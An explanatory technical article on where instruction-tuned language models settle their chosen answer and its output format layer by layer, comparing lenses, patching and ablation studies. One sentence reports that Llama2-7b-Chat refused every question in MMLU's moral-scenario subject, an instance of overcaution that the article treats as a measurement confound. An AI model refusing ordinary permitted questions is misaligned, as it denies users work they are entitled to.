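# Where instruction-tuned language models settle their answer and its output format, layer by layer, and why

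## How a layered model arrives at an answer and at its form

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the computation through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, before the first word appears. Because the layers run in a fixed order, we can ask at what depth a feature of the output becomes stable. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, for example, its output has to favour one option and express it in some form, such as a bare letter, a full sentence, or a field in JSON, a data format that programs use to exchange information. Both the choice and the form can depend on the first word of the reply, but they may become stable at different depths.

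### From prompt to next token

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix then maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version uses vectors of 1,600 numbers, according to the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. More recent mid-sized models use longer vectors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a typical one, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

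Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no computing of its own; at any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head assigns a weight to its own position and to each earlier one, forms a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at its own. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes next and transforms the vector within a single position, with no access to the others. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps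 as additions, which in words come to this:

- stream after attention = stream before the layer + outputs of all heads
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + output of the MLP

Modern models also rescale the vector before each component takes it in, which keeps training stable.

At each position, heads can use information only from that position and earlier ones. The last position of the prompt is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt, and the model computes the next token there. After the last layer, the model rescales that position's vector once more (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of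 all the results.

If a layer raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two tokens' logits is called the logit margin, and it determines the ratio of their probabilities. A margin of 2 makes one token about 7.4 times as probable as the other, and a margin of 6 makes it about 400 times as probable.

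The additive design also lets researchers attribute effects to particular layers. Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is a linear map, Ferrando and colleagues can split each logit into contributions from the individual heads, the MLPs and the original embedding. The final normalisation complicates this, since its scaling factor depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. A preference for option A over option B can therefore enter at a middle layer and remain while later layers change other things.

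### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, so it continues a prompt much as a document would continue. An instruction-tuned model is the same network after further training to follow instructions, usually in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons between responses to train a separate reward model, which predicts their preferences, and then trains the language model towards responses with a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Developers combine these methods differently, so RLHF is a poor name for the whole process. All this training changes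 the network's weights but not its layered design. The input also changes, because prompts for an instruction-tuned model are wrapped in a chat template, whose control tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's turn begins. Templates differ between model families, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) retested 21 instruction-tuned models in their own templates because a shared sentence-completion prompt might have understated their performance.

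This training affects the form of an answer at least as visibly as its content. Researchers used to test base models by ranking the probabilities of the answer options because, according to *Look at the Text* (2024), base models followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret. Instruction-tuned models have their own habits, such as opening with "Sure". *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that call for lists, gives base models worked examples in the prompt to distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to understand the requested format. With these examples, however, base models picked up the list conventions, and instruction tuning improved their compliance only marginally but raised their content scores substantially.

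### Two decisions in one token

Suppose a 32-layer model receives a question with two options, and the likely first tokens of its reply are "A", "B", and "The", as in "The answer is A". The numbers below are invented. Obtaining logits at layer 20 requires a tool such as the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate layer.

| Token | Logit at layer 20 | Probability at layer 20 | Logit at layer 32 | Probability at layer 32 |
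|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 4 | 11.7% | 9 | 98.0% |
| "B" | 2 | 1.6% | 3 | 0.2% |
| "The" | 6 | 86.7% | 5 | 1.8% |

The probabilities come from a softmax over three tokens, ignoring all others for simplicity. At layer 20, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 403.4, which add up to 465.4, so the probability of "A" is 54.6 / 465.4, or 11.7%.

At layer 20, "A" already leads "B" by a margin of 2, and the lead grows to 6 by layer 32, the last layer. This ranking of the candidate answers against each other is answer selection. "A" trails "The" by 2 at layer 20 but leads it by 4 at layer 32, so a bare letter overtakes an opening word somewhere in between. This is output formatting, the choice of the form in which the answer appears, measured against tokens that begin other forms. Calling either of them a decision is shorthand for saying that the order of the relevant tokens no longer changes from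 some layer onwards. If the model had applied the unembedding to the stream at layer 20, the reply would have begun with "The" and might well have gone on to give the same answer, option A.

A study that compares only the option letters cannot detect the formatting decision. Between "A" and "B" alone, "A" has 88.1% of the probability at layer 20 and 99.8% at layer 32, so the answer looks nearly settled by layer 20. The formatting decision doesn't show up in this comparison because, when the letters as a group overtake the opening words, both letter logits rise together and the shared increase cancels out of the difference between them.

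Multiple-choice evaluations usually score only the option letters. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) likewise takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's prediction, but it also plots the strongest token outside the options at each layer. This second curve shows whether the model favors an option letter over other kinds of output. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, including three solved examples in the prompt lifted the predicted letter far above every other token in the last layers. This did not happen without the examples, although accuracy was similar. The examples therefore changed the letter's probability relative to the rest of the vocabulary much more than relative to the other letters.

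The wording of a prompt can also remove the formatting decision. If the prompt ends in "The correct option is: (", little besides a label fits, so "The" is not a serious candidate at any layer. Layer-by-layer readings from such a prompt can show at which layer the model selects an answer, but not where it chooses a format, because the prompt has already fixed the format. Wiegreffe and colleagues end their prompts with "The correct answer is:", which removes most of the formatting decision.

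### How far the two come apart

Real models show the pattern of the example, at least in their final output. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025). They scored the option letters alone, and for several models they also recorded how often the most likely token in the entire vocabulary was a valid letter. They then repeated both measurements with a fixed opening, such as "The correct option is:", inserted at the start of the model's reply.

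For Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the correct letter ranked above the other answer letters in 97.1% of cases on SciQ, a set of science questions, but a letter was the top token overall in only 2.4%. On MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, the figures were 63.1% and 9.5%. The inserted opening, only a few words long, raised the share of valid first letters to 100% on SciQ and 99.3% on MMLU. Accuracy among the letters alone changed far less, rising to 98.3% and 68.4%, so the opening mainly affected the answer's form and had little effect on which letter the model favored. These measurements were taken at the output, so they don't show at which layers the model settles the answer or its form.

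Other models in the same study fit the distinction between answer and form less well. With Microsoft's Phi-4-14B, the opening raised the share of valid letters on MMLU from 10.7% to only 41.2%, so a prefilled phrase does not always settle the form. Google DeepMind's Gemma-2-9B is a more serious problem for the distinction. Scored on letters alone, it reached 33.9% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%; after the opening it reached 72.1%. The model could evidently answer most of the questions, but the letter logits at the ordinary start of its reply hardly reflected that. When the reply is likely to continue in prose, the order of the letters may be a bad guide to the answer the prose would contain. The token "A" is also ambiguous because it may be an article, as in Cappelletti and colleagues' example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C".

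*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares the letter with the highest first-token probability to the option named in the model's full text. For Meta's 2023 model Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, and the text was right more often (41.0% against 34.9%). The mismatch fell to 13.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version and to 9.0% in Mistral's Mixtral 8x7b. Part of the mismatch comes from refusals, which select no option. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenario" subject. Letters-only margins are therefore a proxy for the model's selection, and they are a better proxy in some models than in others.

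The form can also affect the choice of answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) gave models requests such as "Name a tree" and asked for either one plain word or JSON. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories, and the three exceptions were the categories where that answer had been weakest to begin with. JSON did make the answers less varied, however. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports much larger swings. Changing only the output format moved a base model's accuracy by up to 70 points on ARC-C, a set of hard science exam questions, and by 22.5 points on average over six tasks. These swings may not be changes of selection, because accuracy also drops when the scoring program fails to recognise the format of a correct answer. It seems safest to treat selection and formatting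 as two margins that the model computes from the same vector. They can move separately, but sometimes a change in one also changes the other.

### The question and three possible explanations

This section covers the depth at which instruction-tuned models settle each of the two margins, and how the late layers, roughly the last third of the stack, produce the final output. The evidence comes from open-weight models, mostly with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, whose internal states any researcher can inspect. Many of the key studies are preprints from 2025 and 2026.

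Researchers have three explanations to test for the late layers:

- **Competition between candidates.** Several tokens are still close together when they leave the middle layers, and the late layers raise one of them and push down its rivals.
- **A built-in bias of the output matrix.** The unembedding favours certain tokens whatever the question, and the late layers work with that tilt or against it.
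- **Changes made by post-training.** SFT, RLHF or DPO has altered the late layers, or what they respond to, so that an instruction-tuned model settles its output differently from its base model, and perhaps later.

More than one of these may be true of the same model. In the invented example, "A" rises from 4 to 9 while "The" falls from 6 to 5, and any of the three could produce those numbers. To tell them apart, researchers need to take measurements inside the stack of layers and run experiments that alter it.

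## How the depth of a decision is measured

A researcher can read an intermediate state without altering it, or alter it and record how the output changes. These two methods can give different results for the same state. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets beginners try both. Its main example uses the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Read as tokens, the state ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, but copying it into the same layer of a prompt about the Colosseum changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

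The strength of a claim about depth depends on the kind of evidence behind it. Information is readable at a layer if some procedure can extract it from that layer. The model uses the information if changing it changes the output, and needs it if removing it makes the output worse. Information can be readable without being used, and a model can use information it doesn't need if another component supplies the same information.

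### Reading a layer as tokens

The logit lens, which *interpreting GPT* introduced, is the simplest of the instruments. With *h* for the residual stream at the last position after the chosen layer and *W* for the unembedding, its formula is:

- logits at the layer = *W* · norm(*h*)

The logit lens requires no training, but it assumes that *h* can be read as if it were the final stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the final stream is *h* plus the outputs of all later layers, and that the logit lens sets those outputs to zero. This effectively skips the rest of the model, although the model wasn't trained to stop at that layer.

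On GPT-2 this works reasonably well. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of similar design, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. They give two reasons. The outputs of later layers need not average zero, so the network may rely on a constant that the lens leaves out. The directions that carry a given feature also drift from layer to layer, so the unembedding may misread an early state. (The lens also favours certain tokens regardless of the input, which matters for the question of output-matrix bias below.)

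The model may already hold information about its answer even when the lens doesn't show it. In one test in *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2 processed a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". It correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked first in the lens's output only in the very last layers. The lens can't show whether the last position held the word in an unreadable form all along or attention heads fetched it from the earlier position only at the end.

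The tuned lens corrects the reading with a matrix *A* and a constant vector *b* for each layer:

- logits at the layer = *W* · norm(*A* · *h* + *b*)

Belrose and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train only *A* and *b*, on ordinary text, to make the reading at each layer match the model's final distribution as closely as possible. The resulting predictions are much better than the logit lens's at every depth. A lens trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. There was no significant difference on chat data, and on general text the divergence from the final output grew by at most 0.3 bits per byte. Researchers can therefore apply the same corrections to both models when comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version.

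However, a serious objection to using the tuned lens to measure the depth of a decision is that its training rewards it for guessing the final output from anything in the early state that correlates with it, whether or not the model has computed the answer yet. In the Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and missed "Mars". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but produced only meaningless fragments before 58%. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage came entirely from *b*, which is the same for every input.

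The tuned lens tends to place the point where a model settles its answer too early, and the logit lens too late. In a 12-layer model studied in *Darkness Visible* (2026), the tuned lens ranked the correct next token first in 16.2% of cases after the sixth layer, while the logit lens reached a similar figure, 17.0%, only after the eighth. This two-layer gap is as large as some of the effects researchers want to measure, so a reported depth is hard to interpret without knowing which lens was used.

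Belrose and colleagues also found the directions in the residual stream that most influence the tuned lens and deleted them from the model. Deleting them tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output. This suggests that the lens picks up features the model uses, but it doesn't show at which layer the model stops using them. By itself, a reading from either lens shows only that the information can be read at that layer.

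### Crediting a margin to one component

Direct logit attribution uses the split of each logit into component contributions, mentioned earlier, to credit a single head or MLP with its share of a margin:

- contribution to the margin of "A" over "B" = (*w*_A − *w*_B) · (component's output ÷ *s*)

Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the unembedding's vectors for the two tokens, and *s* is the scaling factor of the final normalisation, taken from the complete run. If the normalisation also subtracts a mean or multiplies by fixed weights, the calculation has to include those steps. As an invented example, suppose a head's output adds 1.5 to the logit of "A", 0.2 to that of "B", and −0.8 to that of "The". The head then contributes 1.3 to the answer-selection margin ("A" minus "B") and 2.3 to the output-formatting margin ("A" minus "The").

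The method measures only a component's direct effect on the output. If a middle-layer head fetches the content of the right option and a later MLP uses it to raise the logit for "A", the method attributes the increase to the MLP and almost none of it to the head, even though the MLP needed the content the head fetched. Attribution is therefore biased towards late layers. It shows that a component is "used" in the narrow sense that its output counts in the final sum, but not that the answer would be different without it.

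### Replacing and removing states

Activation patching tests use directly. Lincroft and colleagues describe the standard experiment as three runs of the model. The first run, on the source prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in"), stores the internal states. The second, on a target prompt that differs as little as possible ("The Colosseum is in"), gives the ordinary answer. The third repeats the target prompt, but with the state at one layer and position replaced by the one from the source run. A common score expresses the result as a share of the distance between the two prompts:

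- patching effect = (patched margin − target margin) ÷ (source margin − target margin)

If the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" is −4 on the target prompt, 5 on the source prompt, and 2 after the patch, the patch has raised the margin by 6 of the 9 points separating the two prompts, an effect of 67%. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of effect against depth.

Replacing the whole stream at the last position after the last layer always gives the source prompt's answer, because nothing remains to be computed. The informative point on the curve is the earliest layer at which the patch succeeds. By then, the last position contains enough to determine the answer in the new context, but later layers may still have to convert it into the output. For instance, the state could contain "Paris" as a concept before the model has computed which letter stands for it. A successful patch shows only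 that the state is sufficient for the pair of prompts in the experiment.

Patchscopes, which Lincroft and colleagues describe as a generalisation of patching, read a state by transplanting it into another prompt. The researcher stores a state from the original prompt and runs an unrelated inspection prompt, which could ask the model to repeat or describe a placeholder word. The stored state replaces the model's own at the placeholder. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model's continuation serves as the description of the stored state.

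This avoids the main weakness of the logit lens, because the model's own layers do the decoding and the method doesn't have to assume that early states match the unembedding. But those layers also compute, so they may derive an answer that the original state only implied, and a different inspection prompt may produce a different result. The method shows that the model itself can extract the information, which is a stronger sense of "readable", but it doesn't prove that the model did so on the original prompt. The two kinds of reading can also conflict, as they do in a Llama model discussed below in connection with late corrections.

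Ablation tests whether a model needs a particular component or layer. The researcher sets a component's output to zero, replaces it with its average over many prompts, or skips a whole layer, and then measures how much the margin or the accuracy falls. Setting the output to zero is risky because later layers may rely on the component's average output, and zeroing removes that constant along with the information of interest. Belrose and colleagues make the same objection to the logit lens. Substituting the average keeps the constant.

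Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of the damage from removing a model's last layers. If the model stops producing valid letters, its accuracy falls even when it still ranks the right option above the others. Distinguishing a lost output format from a lost answer requires both margins.

### What the Jacobian lens adds

Gurnee and colleagues also proposed a new instrument, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which aims to get around the problems of both older lenses. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case it records how much each number in the final residual stream moves when one number in an intermediate state moves slightly. The researchers calculated it for 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, and for every position paired with itself and with all later positions, and then averaged. The average for a layer is a matrix, *J*:

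- logits at the layer = *W* · norm(*J* · *h*)

If *J* leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. The tuned lens has nearly the same form, but it learns its matrix to match the network's outputs, whereas *J* comes from the network's response to small changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the older lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, from the J-lens, which describes how a state influences the output.

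There is good evidence that the J-lens can find intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model had to compute a known concept that appeared neither in the prompt nor in the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the other two lenses in all six sets. On the multi-step questions, deleting the directions it identified changed the output roughly twice as much as deleting those identified by either of the other lenses. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers, contained abstract concepts from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and only then switched to the upcoming token.

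The J-lens is the wrong tool for finding the layer at which a model chooses between output tokens. Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely each of three lenses agreed with the model's own next-token distribution, and the J-lens came last, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this a feature, since they did not design the lens to anticipate the output. The three lenses do agree in the last few layers, which matter most for this question.

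In another of their experiments, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions across a band of layers. Accuracy on questions with several reasoning steps fell, to near zero in the heaviest version, but MMLU scores hardly changed. Sonnet 4.5 therefore does not seem to rely on the content this lens makes visible when it picks an option letter on an ordinary exam question, which limits what the J-lens can contribute to the study of multiple-choice answers.

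Formatting may be even harder for the Jacobian lens to detect. A Jacobian is accurate only for small changes around one state, and Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. They show that the directions that survive averaging are those whose effect on the final stream is large and stays roughly the same across successive positions and contexts. They give a document's topic as an example of something stable across positions, and word type as an example of something that changes rapidly. Whether the next token should be a letter or an opening brace is a property of one position, so averaging probably weakens it, though this is an inference from the theory and not the result of a test on formatting. A variant in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reduces the problem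 somewhat by sorting each layer's states into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian separately within each.

In an attempted replication on the two smallest GPT-2 models, the J-lens ranked the model's eventual top token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in one model and at 22 of 23 in the other, and more data did not help. This is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it may seem, because Gurnee and colleagues also report that the logit lens is better at next-token prediction, and GPT-2 is the family on which the logit lens was developed and works well. The replication did not test the recovery of intermediate concepts, where the J-lens is supposed to be better. It did find that the J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is a more serious problem for a method that averages over later positions. However, both models have fewer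 than 400 million parameters, and neither is instruction-tuned.

Because the J-lens matrix depends on a model's weights, an instruction-tuned model needs its own lens. *Silent Dissent* (2026) calculated a new one from 100 text sequences for its test of Google's Gemma, since the available lens came from the base model.

### When an answer counts as settled

Each lens produces a curve over the layers, and a researcher still has to choose which point on the curve counts as the decision. Studies use different rules for this, and the rules can pick different layers even when the measurements are perfect. The table shows an invented model with six layers and three candidate tokens. X is the most probable token at the final layer. The last column is the convergence gap, the KL divergence from the distribution at that layer to the final one, which is the sum over all tokens of *p*_final · ln(*p*_final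 ÷ *p*_layer).

| Layer | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Probability of Z | Rank of X | Convergence gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 35% | 3 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 25% | 45% | 30% | 3 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 40% | 45% | 15% | 2 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 1 | 0 |

Three rules for locating the decision give different depths for the same run. The first picks the layer with the steepest rise in rank. This is layer 3 (50% of the depth), where X climbs from third place to first, although Y is ahead again at layer 4. The second counts the answer as settled from the layer after the last one that disagrees with the output. Layer 4 is the last to disagree, so the answer is settled from layer 5 (83%). The third picks the layer at which the convergence gap drops below a threshold and stays there. With a threshold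 of 0.1 nats, this is layer 6 (100%).

Only the second of the three rules matches the meaning of "settled" used so far, that the order of the tokens no longer changes. The steepest rise marks the layer with the largest single gain, which is reasonable to look for, but that gain may not last. Under the second rule, when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny fluctuation in a late layer can move the settling point by many layers, so the margin between the tokens should be reported with it.

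The convergence gap measures something different from the ranking. It hardly changes between layers 3 and 4, although the top-ranked candidate changes, and it falls by more than a third of a nat between layers 5 and 6, although the ranking stays the same. In this example, most of the late change is a rise in the probability of the candidate that already ranks first.

The convergence gap also combines the choice of answer with the choice of format. In the earlier example of a 32-layer model, "A" already led "B" at layer 20, but "The" led both. The gap at that layer is 2.0 nats over all three tokens but 0.11 nats over the two letters alone, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 100%, so nearly all of it comes from format. A large gap in the late layers of an instruction-tuned model is therefore not evidence that the answer is still unsettled.

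Some studies record the first layer at which the correct token ranks first, but this doesn't reliably show where the prediction settles, because the token can lose that rank in later layers. *Darkness Visible* gives the share of tokens that first reach the top rank at each layer of its 12-layer model. These shares add up to 47%, while the model's accuracy at the output is 39%, so for about 8% of tokens the correct continuation ranked first at some layer but not at the output. The figures come from the tuned lens, and some of those early leads may be lucky guesses by the lens.

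*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses the logit lens to rank the four option tokens against each other at every layer. It then groups the options by their final rank and averages each group's rank at each layer over all the questions. The resulting curve is easy to read, but it can hide how individual questions behave. If the winning option jumps to first place at layer 10 in half the questions and at layer 25 in the other half, the average shows two smaller steps, a pattern that no single question follows. The ranking also leaves out formatting, as do other measurements that compare only the option letters.

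### Layers that compensate or cancel

All of these measurements are harder to interpret when components respond to one another. Removing a component often does less damage than its contribution would suggest, because later components make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect.

Part of this compensation requires no adaptation by later layers. Suppose a head contributes 2 to a margin of 6, so that removing it should leave 4. If the head's output also added to the stream's overall size, removing it shrinks the stream, say from 10 to 8. The final normalisation divides by this size, so it scales everything else up by 10 ÷ 8, and the margin is 5. If a later head then responds to the changed stream by adding another 0.5, the margin ends at 5.5. Direct attribution correctly gives the removed head a contribution of 2 in the ordinary run, but ablation shows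 a loss of only 0.5 because the rescaling and the later head make up the other 1.5.

A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a layer does nothing. A useful control is to hold the later components at their original values so that they can't respond to the ablation. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control in an experiment that swapped one concept for another using only the part of the concepts' vectors that their lens does not capture. The new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 5% of trials. When they fixed the lens-readable part at every layer and position, the effect vanished, so later layers had evidently been rebuilding that part from the rest.

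Cancellation also occurs in undisturbed runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major families of open models. The correction appears on nearly all tokens, and its strength depends on what the previous layer added. It affects a small part of the space of possible directions, while other directions are amplified. The researchers hypothesize that a layer may add several candidate features and that later layers then filter out the unsuitable ones. The cancellation emerges during pretraining, so instruction tuning can't be its original cause.

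If layer 20 adds 3 to the margin of "A" and layer 21 subtracts 2.5, the steepest rise places the decision at layer 20, although only 0.5 of that rise remains after layer 21. Direct attribution also gives layer 20 a large role. Ablating layer 20 may lower the margin by only 0.5, because layer 21 then has less to cancel. This looks like self-repair even though nothing has been repaired. Attributing the change to both layers together would give 0.5, which is closer to what reaches the output.

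The correction is strongest on punctuation and numbers. Multiple-choice prompts often end in a colon or an opening bracket, which is where researchers take their readings. A spike at one of these positions is somewhat suspect unless it persists through the next layer.

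## Choosing between answer options in the middle layers

Multiple-choice questions with lettered options are convenient for studying how a model decides, because the prompt lists the candidates and the model's choice appears in a single token. Wiegreffe and colleagues combined activation patching with the logit lens to find the layers responsible for the choice, measuring at the last token of the prompt.

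Two of their three question sets are the standard benchmarks MMLU and HellaSwag. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a sentence. The third set is a copying task they created. A typical item states that corn is yellow and then asks what colour corn is, with "yellow" among four options. When asked for the word itself, every model they tested gave the right colour every time, so an error in the lettered version must come from the multiple-choice format.

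Before examining any model's internals, the researchers checked whether it answered reliably. They gave it each question in 12 versions, combining four positions for the correct option with three sets of labels. They then kept the best performer from each of three families: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct.

### Where a transplant changes the letter

The patching experiment uses two prompts that ask the same question, with the correct option listed first in one (answer A) and second in the other (answer B). The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions. One layer at a time, they copied the state at the last position from the second prompt into the first and recorded the logits of all four letters.

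Olmo 7B Instruct has 32 layers. On the copying task, layer 24 was the first where a patch changed the predicted letter, and no later layer undid the change. Layer 24 also had the main effect on HellaSwag, with small contributions from layers 22 and 23. HellaSwag is much harder for this model than copying a colour, so layer 24 seems to do something needed for any question in this format, whatever knowledge the answer depends on.

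Patching attention and MLPs separately traced the effect to attention, and patching individual heads on a subset of HellaSwag traced it to a single head in layer 24. This makes sense, since only attention can move information from the options to the last position. If a single head moves this information, that would also explain why the change is abrupt.

Wiegreffe and colleagues call these middle layers, but layer 24 of 32 is 75% of the way through the stack.

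It is less clear what information the head passes on. In another experiment, the right option stayed in the same place but the labels changed from letters to the numbers 1 to 4, and the decisive layer was 29. The researchers suggest that layer 24 may encode the right option's position in the list and layer 29 the label found there. If so, Olmo selects an option about five layers before it selects that option's token.

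The experiment covers only correct answers, so it can't show whether the model produces wrong ones through the same process. It also replaces states only at the last position, so a choice the model had already made at an earlier position would appear to happen when its result reached the last one.

### The heads that raise the chosen letter

After layer 24, the state contains enough information to determine the letter, but the logit lens does not show it clearly until later. The lens shows the largest increases for the predicted letter at layers 26 and 29. The researchers propose that it takes a couple more layers to turn the information into higher scores for the right token.

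Attention and MLPs contribute differently to this increase. Both strongly raise the logits of the four answer letters at layer 29, but the MLP raises all four by about the same amount, so it hardly changes the margins between them. Attention widens these answer-selection margins at layers 26, 27 and 29, even though it has only half as many parameters per layer as the MLP (about 67 million against 135 million). The MLP may widen the output-formatting margin if it raises letters more than other tokens.

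In each layer, only one to four of Olmo's 32 heads have a noticeable direct effect on any of the option letters. Most of these heads favour one letter over another, and some have roles specific to particular letters. The full mechanism is probably larger, since these counts leave out indirect effects. The Llama and Qwen models show a similar pattern at different layers. In Qwen, the letter A has a fairly strong lead at layer 20 of 28 whatever the right answer is, possibly because "A" is a common token, but the letters behave alike from layer 22 onwards.

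Models can learn this skill without instruction tuning. Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested checkpoints from the Allen Institute's pretraining of the Olmo base model. Accuracy on the copying task rose from near chance to almost 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, out of about 652,000. At that stage the correct letter scored only slightly higher than the others, and the margin widened over the rest of pretraining. On the harder benchmarks, even the finished base model had small margins when it answered correctly.

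### A sharp jump in the ranking

*The Hard Decision Layer* makes a stronger claim, that each model settles on its answer at one fixed layer. This is the layer where the average rank of the model's final answer among the four option letters, as read by the logit lens, improves most. The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models on 100 random questions from each of four datasets, reduced to four options where necessary: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (combining facts), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions).

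Each group of three figures in the table gives the percentages of correct answers before that layer, from that layer on, and at the output.

| Model | Layer | Depth | CommonsenseQA | QASC | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 24 / 63 / 80 | 28 / 59 / 74 | 25 / 45 / 59 | 29 / 41 / 32 (layer 23) |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 63% | 45 / 68 / 76 | 38 / 56 / 62 | 30 / 46 / 49 | 27 / 33 / 37 |
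| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 26 / 87 / 86 | 31 / 70 / 72 | 23 / 58 / 61 | 24 / 40 / 41 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 80% | 30 / 56 / 72 | 27 / 51 / 67 | 32 / 45 / 47 | 27 / 36 / 41 (layer 33) |

*The Hard Decision Layer* has inconsistent captions for the first two figures in each group. In one caption, they are averages over all layers before the jump and over all layers from the jump onwards; in another, they are the values at the layer just before the jump and at the jump. If they are averages, accuracy at the jump is probably lower than the middle figure, because that average includes later layers, most of which are more accurate.

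Qwen fits the claim well. Its accuracy is close to chance before layer 25 and within three points of the final value afterwards. At layer 25, the eventual winner's average rank is between 1.01 and 1.09, depending on the dataset. The eventual winner ranks second or lower whenever another letter leads, so these averages mean that another letter leads on at most 9 questions in 100.

Llama fits this pattern much less well. It gains another 14 to 17 points after layer 18 on three of the four datasets. On MMLU-Pro, the letter that eventually wins has an average rank of 1.97 at that layer. Since it can rank no lower than fourth, another letter must still have led in at least 33 of the 100 questions. Granite gains 16 points after its jump on both CommonsenseQA and QASC. For these models, the jump is the largest single step towards the answer, but the order of the options keeps changing afterwards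 in many questions. This weakens the study's suggestion that developers could remove the later layers with little loss.

Mistral departs from the pattern before its jump, when it scores 45% on CommonsenseQA and 38% on QASC. With 100 questions, the standard error around a chance score of 25% is about 4 points, so these results are very unlikely to be luck. The lens could evidently detect some information about the answer before layer 20.

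Llama's largest step on SuperGPQA comes at layer 23 instead of 18, and accuracy then falls from 41% to 32%. These questions are so hard for the model that its final score is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the answer letters may be too close together for the largest step to mean much. The result still conflicts with the claim that the layer is the same for every dataset.

Fine-tuning moved Llama's SuperGPQA layer to 18, so it is also an exception to the claim that fine-tuning leaves the layer in place. The layer did not move in the seven other combinations of model and dataset. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset.

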